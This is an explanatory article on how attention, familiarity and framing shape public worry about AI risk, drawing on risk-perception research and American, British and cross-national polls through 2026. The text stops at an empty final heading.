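# Public concern about AI risk and how attention, understanding and framing change it

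## How people judge risks they know little about

Public concern about AI risk is the worry that the general public, rather than researchers or officials, reports about harm from artificial intelligence. The possible harms range from lost jobs and fraud to human extinction. Pollsters measure this worry with surveys. Psychologists and political scientists study what changes it, usually by giving randomly chosen groups different things to read and comparing their answers.

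Few people can check for themselves how likely any of these harms is. Besides evidence, their answers also depend on whether they were already thinking about the subject, how much they know about the technology, and how the question is worded. Psychologists found this in the 1970s when they asked Americans about nuclear power, pesticides and food additives, and much of the thinking about public opinion on AI draws on their findings.

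A poll in which most people say they are worried shows only that concern was high that day. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether reading a few paragraphs of text would change the answers, follow-up surveys to find out whether the worry lasts a month, and evidence about voting to find out whether it loses politicians any votes.

### The main terms

Salience is how much of a person's attention a risk holds at the moment of judging it. An airline passenger who has just watched the safety demonstration is thinking about crashes, but an hour later, halfway through a film, she probably isn't. Concern is the worry about a risk that a person reports in a survey, as when a parent ticks "very worried" about a child cycling to school. People can report concern about a risk they rarely think about. In *Public perceptions of electromagnetic fields and environmental health risks*, a survey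 by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), people rated their worry about electromagnetic fields near the middle of a seven-point scale, but scored only 2 out of 7 for how often they thought or talked about them.

The type of question matters because of that gap. A prompted question names the risk and asks how worried the respondent is. An unprompted question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", leaves respondents to think of the risk themselves.

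Concern also differs from perceived risk, which most of the older studies measured. Someone may think their bicycle is likely to be stolen and still not worry much about it. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes a long line of theories that distinguish beliefs about how likely and how severe a harm is from feelings such as fear. Results about perceived risk apply only roughly to concern.

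Familiarity is how much a person has heard of or used a technology, usually by their own account. Understanding is how much the person knows about how it works, which researchers measure with test questions. Many people who drive every day are familiar with cars but can't explain what the clutch does, which would take some understanding.

Framing means describing the same thing in words that stress one aspect of it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of seat belts. A fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, which makes buckling up for any one trip look pointless. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 1 in 3. In a small pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures liked seat belts better than people who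 considered single trips, but nobody had yet checked whether they went on to wear them.

Existential risk from AI also needs to be separated from immediate harms. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or may soon cause, such as job loss, bias, fraud and misinformation. A person can worry about one or both, so people asked about "the risks of AI" may have different risks in mind.

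Finally, survey results depend on who answers. For a probability sample, pollsters recruit people at random from the population. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often for a small payment, and those who join can differ from those who don't. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) recruited participants for *What makes risk acceptable?* through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of these participants, 52% were Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 31% and 24% nationally. Such a sample is a poor guide to how many Americans fear something, but it is more useful in a survey experiment, where researchers randomly assign respondents different texts or wordings, because a similar mix of people reads each version.

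### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, the best-known account of how people estimate unfamiliar risks, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

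In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2016 repeat in which about 2,900 people made the same mistake, with an average effect of half a standard deviation.

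The letter result may have another explanation. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they picked their five from those eight. A person who had noticed that most consonants are more common in first place would get all five wrong without recalling any examples. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They played people recorded lists of 39 names, in which 19 very famous people were of one sex and 20 less famous people were of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that there were more names of the sex with the very famous people. A separate group tried to write down the names and recalled on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others.

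Later researchers tried to show that the feeling of ease itself affects people's judgments, independently of what they recall. Their experiments typically had people list a few or many examples of something before judging it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication can account for all 200 significant results in that literature. If so, the number or vividness of the examples may matter more than how easily they come to mind. This distinction matters little for public opinion about AI, because a film or news story supplies the example either way.

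People judging the risk of extinction from AI have no past cases to recall. Tversky and Kahneman thought that for such one-off events people construct a story leading from the present to the outcome, and judge the event likely if a plausible story comes to mind easily. They suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more probable for a while. They similarly called the effect of passing an overturned car on drivers "temporary", and nothing in their theory requires such changes to last.

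People give too little weight to possibilities they haven't thought of. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A different group saw the diagram with three branches missing. They should have attributed 46.8% to "other" to cover the missing causes, but their estimate was only double the first group's. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. Answers about AI risk may similarly depend on which dangers the questionnaire lists.

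Researchers have often used this theory to blame the news for mistaken fears. In a 1978 study, Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Newspapers of the time covered violent deaths far more than disease. Pachur (2024) reanalysed those data along with later German and Swiss data in *The perception of dramatic risks*. The media overplayed dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the American study. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances, and the pooled data favoured that link by about 120 to 1.

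People seem able to discount what they have seen on the news, at least when they have better evidence. Most people have better evidence about heart disease, but nobody has any about a catastrophe caused by AI. Pachur's result doesn't show whether people without such evidence rely on the media or still discount what they see there. The result is also about estimates of how many people die, and Pachur allows that coverage may still affect how worried people are.

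### Dread and the unknown

Availability explains why a hazard might seem frequent, but not why people fear nuclear power more than X-rays, when both involve radiation. To study that question, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to order 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky, as described in their early article *Rating the Risks*. Participants gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Experts' scores closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, while lay people's scores followed it only moderately. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest.

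To find out what else lay people had in mind, the researchers had them rate every hazard on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether science understands it, whether it kills many people at once, and whether it inspires gut-level dread. Many of the ratings rose and fell together: people tended to describe voluntary risks as well known and controllable too. Factor analysis is a statistical method for reducing such overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, it approximates each standardised rating as

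rating ≈ a × (unknown) + b × (dread)

where every hazard has one score for "unknown" and one for "dread", and the weights a and b show how strongly a characteristic belongs to each. Two dimensions were enough to account for 80% of the variation in the original 1978 ratings. The dread factor covers hazards that feel terrible, uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The unknown factor covers hazards that seem new and poorly understood, with delayed effects. A later review, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, adds a further dimension for how many people a hazard exposes.

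Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 usable participants. They found the same two factors, which now accounted for 84% of the variation, and the ranking of the hazards by risk had hardly changed. Some of the participants' average ratings, on seven-point scales, illustrate how the hazards compare.

| Hazard | Dread (7 = great dread) | Deaths at once (7 = catastrophic) | Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | Newness (7 = old) |
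|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 3.59 | 3.73 |
| Food preservatives | 2.44 | 2.86 | 4.73 | 4.34 |
| X-rays | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.89 | 4.90 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.56 | 4.10 | 2.14 | 5.70 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 2.22 | 6.42 |

X-rays and nuclear power are about equally mysterious to the people exposed to them, but people dread nuclear power far more. Slovic and colleagues suspected that nuclear weapons explained the difference. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. Perceptions of a hazard can also change. In 1978, nuclear power stood out on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013, people still dreaded it, but it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor.

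Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of Risk" extended the method to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. It reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. The link between fear and demand for protection looks less secure than the two factors themselves. In the 1978 study, people tended to want more risk reduction for hazards they judged riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average people wanted them hardly any safer. So it would be unwise to infer support for regulation from a measure of fear alone.

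In 2013, people judged hazards that scored higher on dread to be riskier, but they judged hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor to be less risky, by about the same amount. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the characteristics, people did judge newer hazards to be riskier, but they also gave higher risk ratings to hazards whose dangers were well known to those facing them, such as smoking and firefighting. These estimates are uncertain because the nine characteristics overlap and there were only 30 hazards, but they count against any simple rule that people fear what they don't understand.

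### What this research predicts about AI

One prediction is that attention raises concern more for an unfamiliar risk than for a familiar one. Slovic and colleagues argued that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem more threatening, whatever the evidence shows. They imagined an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by listing the unlikely ways it could leak, and whose listeners go home thinking they'd had no idea so much could go wrong. They also pointed to the biologists who raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms, and soon regretted it as the public debate grew heated. Attention should raise concern less for a familiar risk, since people have heard most of it before, and *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024) reports an asymmetry of this kind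 for electromagnetic fields. The prediction is about how much concern rises, so it can hold even if unfamiliar hazards seem less risky at first, as they did in 2013.

It also seems plausible that people who know little about AI are easier to sway, since a new fact adds more to what they know. But they may get nothing from an argument they can't follow, and they may already have firm views about technology companies or government. Slovic and colleagues noted that people tend to interpret new information in line with what they already believe. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, some people concluded that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, and others that the safety systems had worked.

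The remaining prediction is that threatening or alien descriptions add to both effects. A text that presents AI as beyond human control and able to kill large numbers of people at once gives it the qualities that define the dread factor. Like any text about AI, it also draws attention to the subject. An experiment that compares a frightening text with no text can't separate these two influences. It needs a third group that reads a neutral text about AI, and a measure of how much each reader understood about AI beforehand.

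## What polls show about concern over AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys for the research website Our World in Data. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser used only probability samples because opt-in polls can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

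The five surveys came from Pew, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos, which polled for ABC News and The Washington Post. Quinnipiac phoned random numbers. The other four pollsters surveyed standing panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to random addresses.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
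|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488, mostly online | AI's growing use in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Gallup–Bentley | May 4–11 | 3,270, online | AI in general | 9% positive, a larger share negative |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397, by phone | AI's effect on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320, online | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% negative, 35% equal, 18% positive |
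| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545, online | AI's effect on society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

Whether most Americans give a negative view of AI depends on the answers they can choose from. Pew and Annenberg let people say that the good and the bad balance out, and more than a third did. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI would do more good or more harm, and most people chose harm. In Annenberg's survey, 39% expected a negative impact, more than twice the share who expected a positive one. So critics of AI outnumber enthusiasts, but some of these surveys don't support the claim that most Americans are against AI.

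### Pew's question since 2021

Pew has asked Americans nearly the same question six times, so its results can show a trend. The question is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives percentages for all adults, then the "more concerned" share in two age groups.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
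|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and early August 2023. Concern was flat for a year before that and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so changes as small as those of the last three years could be due to chance.

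In the 2021 survey, Pew first defined AI briefly as programs that learn to do human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew Research Center (2026) notes the change in wording in a footnote and reports all six surveys as one series. The change makes 2021 an imperfect baseline, but it can't explain the jump, because Pew had already adopted the current wording by December 2022, when only 38% were more concerned than excited.

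OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before that December survey, so concern jumped in the months when chatbots became widely known. Over the same period, the "equally" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five. On balance, more of the newly concerned came from the "equally" group than from the "more excited" group, although the totals can't show which individuals changed their minds.

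Between 2023 and 2026, the overall "more concerned" share stayed flat, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, point out that 2026 was the first year a majority of the under-30s chose "more concerned". Margins of error are wider for a single age group than for the whole sample, but both changes are too large and steady to attribute to chance.

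Another limitation of Pew's question is that it records only whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Questions about particular harms suggest that some people's views became more negative while the results of the main question barely changed. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew conducted another survey, of 5,273 adults, on October 12–18, 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people in that survey worried AI was moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and school education also rose sharply, with young adults accounting for much of the increase.

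The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, so its data can show how steady individuals' views were. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers about AI's impact on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month, a matter of fact rather than opinion, was 0.66, so people's views of AI were about as steady as their reports of using it. This is evidence against the idea that most people make up an answer on the spot, although plenty of individuals did give a different answer the second time.

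The overall share expecting AI to have a negative impact hardly changed between the two interviews, going from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

### Which harms people expect

Annenberg also asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years in 13 areas of life, splitting the list between its spring and summer surveys. People were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. Majorities also expected harm to children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). Someone who gives a single answer about "AI" has to weigh benefits in areas like medicine against harms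 in areas like privacy, which may be why so many choose the middle option when they can.

People tend to see these risks as falling on the country more than on themselves. In an October 2025 web survey of 2,519 adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 49% rated AI as mostly or very risky for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. Annenberg found a similar gap on work. While 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, only 29% were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Part of that gap exists because another 30% weren't working, but even among those with work, only about four in ten were worried.

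### The threat to human survival

None of Annenberg's 13 areas covers existential risk, but Quinnipiac's pollsters asked about it in September 2026: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

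Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival, which is a fair reading if "could" covers any chance at all. But the poll doesn't measure how many people think such a catastrophe is likely, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% still has good reason to be very concerned. The poll also took place shortly after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure.

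Older polls provide a rough baseline. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do almost everything people do. 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and another 22% thought the effect would be bad on balance. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

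The 46% and 73% figures, from polls three and a half years apart, don't measure the same thing. Something can threaten human survival without ending the human race, so more people can agree with Quinnipiac's wording than with YouGov's. YouGov also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, while Quinnipiac phones random numbers. The 2018 question is even less comparable because people had to choose one outcome from a range, and someone who feared extinction but thought a good result more likely would have had no reason to choose extinction. Concern about extinction has probably grown since 2018, but we don't know by how much.

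### Speed and regulation

In the latest AP-NORC Center poll on the pace of AI development, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

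The September warnings alone don't explain these results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, for February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure, 71%, from an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in May. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did, which may explain some of the difference.

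More Americans want AI development to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, the most popular of four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That 30% is still a large share for a position that would halt the main work of some of the world's richest companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

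Support for regulation is higher. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. On requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% opposed. Mentioning the delay makes this a better test of support than asking about safety alone, but a delay is little sacrifice for people who already think AI is developing too fast. Interviewers did not ask whether people would accept higher prices or give up a chatbot they liked.

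In the summer of 2026, Annenberg asked about the current state of AI regulation rather than a proposal. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The majority is smaller than in Quinnipiac's poll but still large.

Polls are less clear on whom people would trust to write the rules. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

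### Other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 of the 25 countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

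The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026 and asked whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that answers were most negative on balance in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. They were most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Brazil ranks near the top for worry about AI in Pew's survey and near the top for optimism in Public First's. Both results could be right, because a person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect it to bring the country jobs and better services. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth. The make-up of the samples may matter too. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less or have less education were more likely to be concerned. An online survey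 will miss some of these people, especially in countries where fewer people are online.

Public First didn't poll in China. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that people in China and India were often more optimistic than people in the United States and Great Britain. The review concentrated on North America and Europe and didn't search the literature systematically, so it is weak evidence about China or India. Public First's more recent result for India agrees with it.

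British opinion looks much like American opinion, but with more people undecided. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April 2026 Opinium poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, weighted to match the population. In the poll, 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI and 28% disagreed. While 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, 39% disagreed and nearly a third took neither side. Almost half would rather avoid technologies based on AI, although 43% expected to use it in future and 26% did not.

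People worried more about jobs than about AI in general. In Britain, 69% of the public were worried about the economic effects of job losses, and 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created. Employers were almost as worried about the economy (63%), but only 37% expected such a large loss of jobs.

### Parties, sexes, ages and users

Democrats in the United States are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, who used to be the more concerned party. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, according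 to Roser, the figures were 49% and 56%. The national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2026, so Democrats must have become more concerned while Republicans became less so.

The parties differ more on what to do about AI than on how they feel about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. This may be partly because Republicans control the White House, so Republicans who complain about too little regulation are also criticizing their own president. But the parties have also differed on the risks themselves. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans in an opt-in September poll called the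 risks of AI very serious. Eleven months earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no difference in how risky the two parties thought AI was for society. Even so, majorities of Republicans want a slower pace and more regulation, so AI is far from a normal partisan issue.

Women are more negative about AI than men in almost every country polled. Poushter and colleagues found them more likely to be concerned in the 25-country survey. In Britain, 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, compared with 30% and 35% of men. The gap in perceived risk is small in the United States, where 51% of women and 45% of men surveyed by Eom and colleagues thought AI mostly or very risky for society.

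Across the 25 countries, older people were more likely to be concerned than excited. In the United States, which age group is most worried depends on the question. On Pew's question in June 2026, people aged 65 and over were still the most concerned group, at 59%, with the under-30s just behind. But Annenberg found that 47% of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of people over 65. Eom and colleagues also found that the youngest adults saw the most risk. The results probably differ because Pew's question measures concern against excitement. Only 4% of Americans over 65 are more excited than concerned, and when people have so little enthusiasm, even mild worry can outweigh it.

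British university students are a partial exception. They were much more likely than the general public to think AI is positive for humanity (43% against 24%), and a majority of male students thought so. But they were just as worried as the general public about the economic effects of job losses, and a third of them expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the general public.

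People who use AI often have a much better opinion of it. Annenberg divided its respondents by how much they had used AI in the past month:

| Use in the past month | Negative impact on the US | Positive impact on the US | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 9% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 40% | 14% | 70% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% | 63% |

People who use AI may be less concerned about it because trying it eases their fears, or because people who dislike AI avoid it. The national trend doesn't support the first explanation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that more Americans were using chatbots, while views of AI still leaned negative. According to Good Faith Media's report on the survey, *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024,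 but 40% expected AI to be bad for society and only 16% expected it to be good. If use reduced concern, Pew's main measure of concern should have fallen between 2024 and 2026, unless something else was pushing it up.

Frequent AI users share many of the worries of people who never use it. Nearly two-thirds of frequent users want more regulation, and 69% expect AI to have a negative impact on privacy, compared with 68% of non-users.

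### The public and AI researchers

AI researchers are far more positive than the public about AI's benefits, but they have similar ideas about its harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online, analysed 4,260 completed surveys and compared the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks or balanced them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, didn't believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

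Both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose less social contact.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers, in an open question, to name the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and policy debates, and as a sign that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology.

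That 3% isn't comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, so the gap doesn't show that the public is panicking about something experts dismiss. Quinnipiac asked a prompted question, while the researchers answered an unprompted one and could name only one worry. A researcher who thought extinction quite possible but fraud certain might well have written "fraud". O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act in line with human values, in a separate category, which another 4% named.

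The researchers' answers date from June and July 2024, which is old for this field, and only 7.6% of the people invited took part. The respondents came from 92 countries, so the comparison with Britain is rough, although researchers working in the UK didn't differ much from the rest.

Other surveys have found the same difference in optimism. Pew compared the American public with 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to improve the way people work over the following two decades, compared with 23% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public saw both. People who know the field seem to see more benefit in AI, but not necessarily less risk. In Pew's comparison, both the experts and the public wanted more regulation.

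## Concern people volunteer and concern they report when asked

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival. In the same month, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the "advancement of computers/technology" when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Most of the gap comes from what the interviewers asked rather than from the quality of the samples, since both organisations phone random numbers.

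### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps. A respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and fits that judgement to one of the available answers. Most people do this in a few seconds.

Suppose a nurse gets both calls. Gallup's interviewer asks her, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and reads out no options. She takes the question to mean whatever is going most wrong at the moment. She recalls her rent, an argument about immigration on the radio and a politician she can't stand, decides that the rent is the worst, and says "the cost of living". Gallup's staff later put her answer into a category. She didn't think of AI, so she never judged whether it was important.

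When Quinnipiac's interviewer asks a respondent how concerned she is about AI's threat to human survival, she starts thinking about a possibility that wasn't on her mind a minute ago. She searches her memory for anything relevant and recalls a film and a headline about rogue AI agents. She might also remember that a chatbot helped her son with his homework, but that has little to do with human survival. Nobody asks her to compare the threat with other worries, such as her rent. If she feels slightly uneasy, "somewhat concerned" is probably the closest of the four answers, and she is counted in the 73% who report concern.

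People can also interpret the same question differently. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often polls the public about AI, noted this problem with YouGov's question about concern that AI might end the human race. When asked "how concerned are you?", some respondents may answer based on how probable they think the outcome is, some on how bad it would be, and some on how anxious they feel.

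A "threat to human survival" is just as open to interpretation. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So some of the 73% may have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot rather than an AI that nobody can switch off.

### What Gallup's 1% measures

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for its July survey, with a margin of error of 4 points. People can give more than one answer, but most don't. The September percentages add up to 133%, or about 1.3 answers per person. Someone who would have ranked AI third among national problems therefore almost certainly didn't mention it.

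The most common answers in September were the government or poor leadership (30%), inflation (13%), the economy in general (11%) and immigration (10%). Technology got 1%, as did crime, terrorism, national security and the environment (including climate change). Few people would take the figure for crime to mean that Americans are unconcerned about it. A low figure on this question means that other problems came to mind first, and it is weak evidence of how people would feel about a risk if asked about it.

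Gallup also has no separate category for AI, so answers about it may be spread across several others. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may simply say "jobs" and be counted under unemployment (1%). Someone who says robots will kill everyone might be counted under technology (1%) or "other non-economic" problems (5%). Even if every answer in these three categories had been about AI, the total would have been no more than 7%. A few more could have been counted under categories such as national security or corporate corruption, while some of the technology answers may have been about other things, such as smartphones. The true share who volunteered a worry about AI was probably below 10%.

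Gallup's surveys also show no sign of a rise. The share of Americans naming technology was already 1% in April 2024 (Gallup, 2024), and it never exceeded 1% between November 2025 and September 2026. But 1% of a Gallup sample is about 12 people, and in several of those months the share was below half a percent, or fewer than six people. The number of Americans who volunteer AI could therefore have doubled since 2024 without showing up in this series.

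### The same voters on both questions

Gallup and Quinnipiac polled different people, and a better comparison would ask the same people both kinds of question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that did roughly this, conducted for the magazine *The Argument* in late May and early June. Of the 3,008 registered voters polled, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

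A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI in their top two. The published figures are whole percentages, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, thinking that AI would probably wipe out humanity made little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

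Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. But the title's "don't care" is too strong, because an issue can come third on a voter's list and still matter to them. Some of these voters may expect extinction long after their own deaths, and others may doubt that any politician could prevent it. Many may also not have meant "likely" very seriously, since people who truly expected a machine to kill them would presumably want to talk about it.

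Voters appear much more interested when a pollster brings up AI and elections together. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This question was also prompted, and voters could agree without giving up a candidate they like on taxes or abortion.

The same poll has better evidence of how settled voters' views are. When interviewers asked which party would do a better job on AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues in the poll, including immigration and the cost of living. Unlike with immigration, many voters seem to have no ready answer about AI and have to work one out.

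### Naming the causes of human extinction

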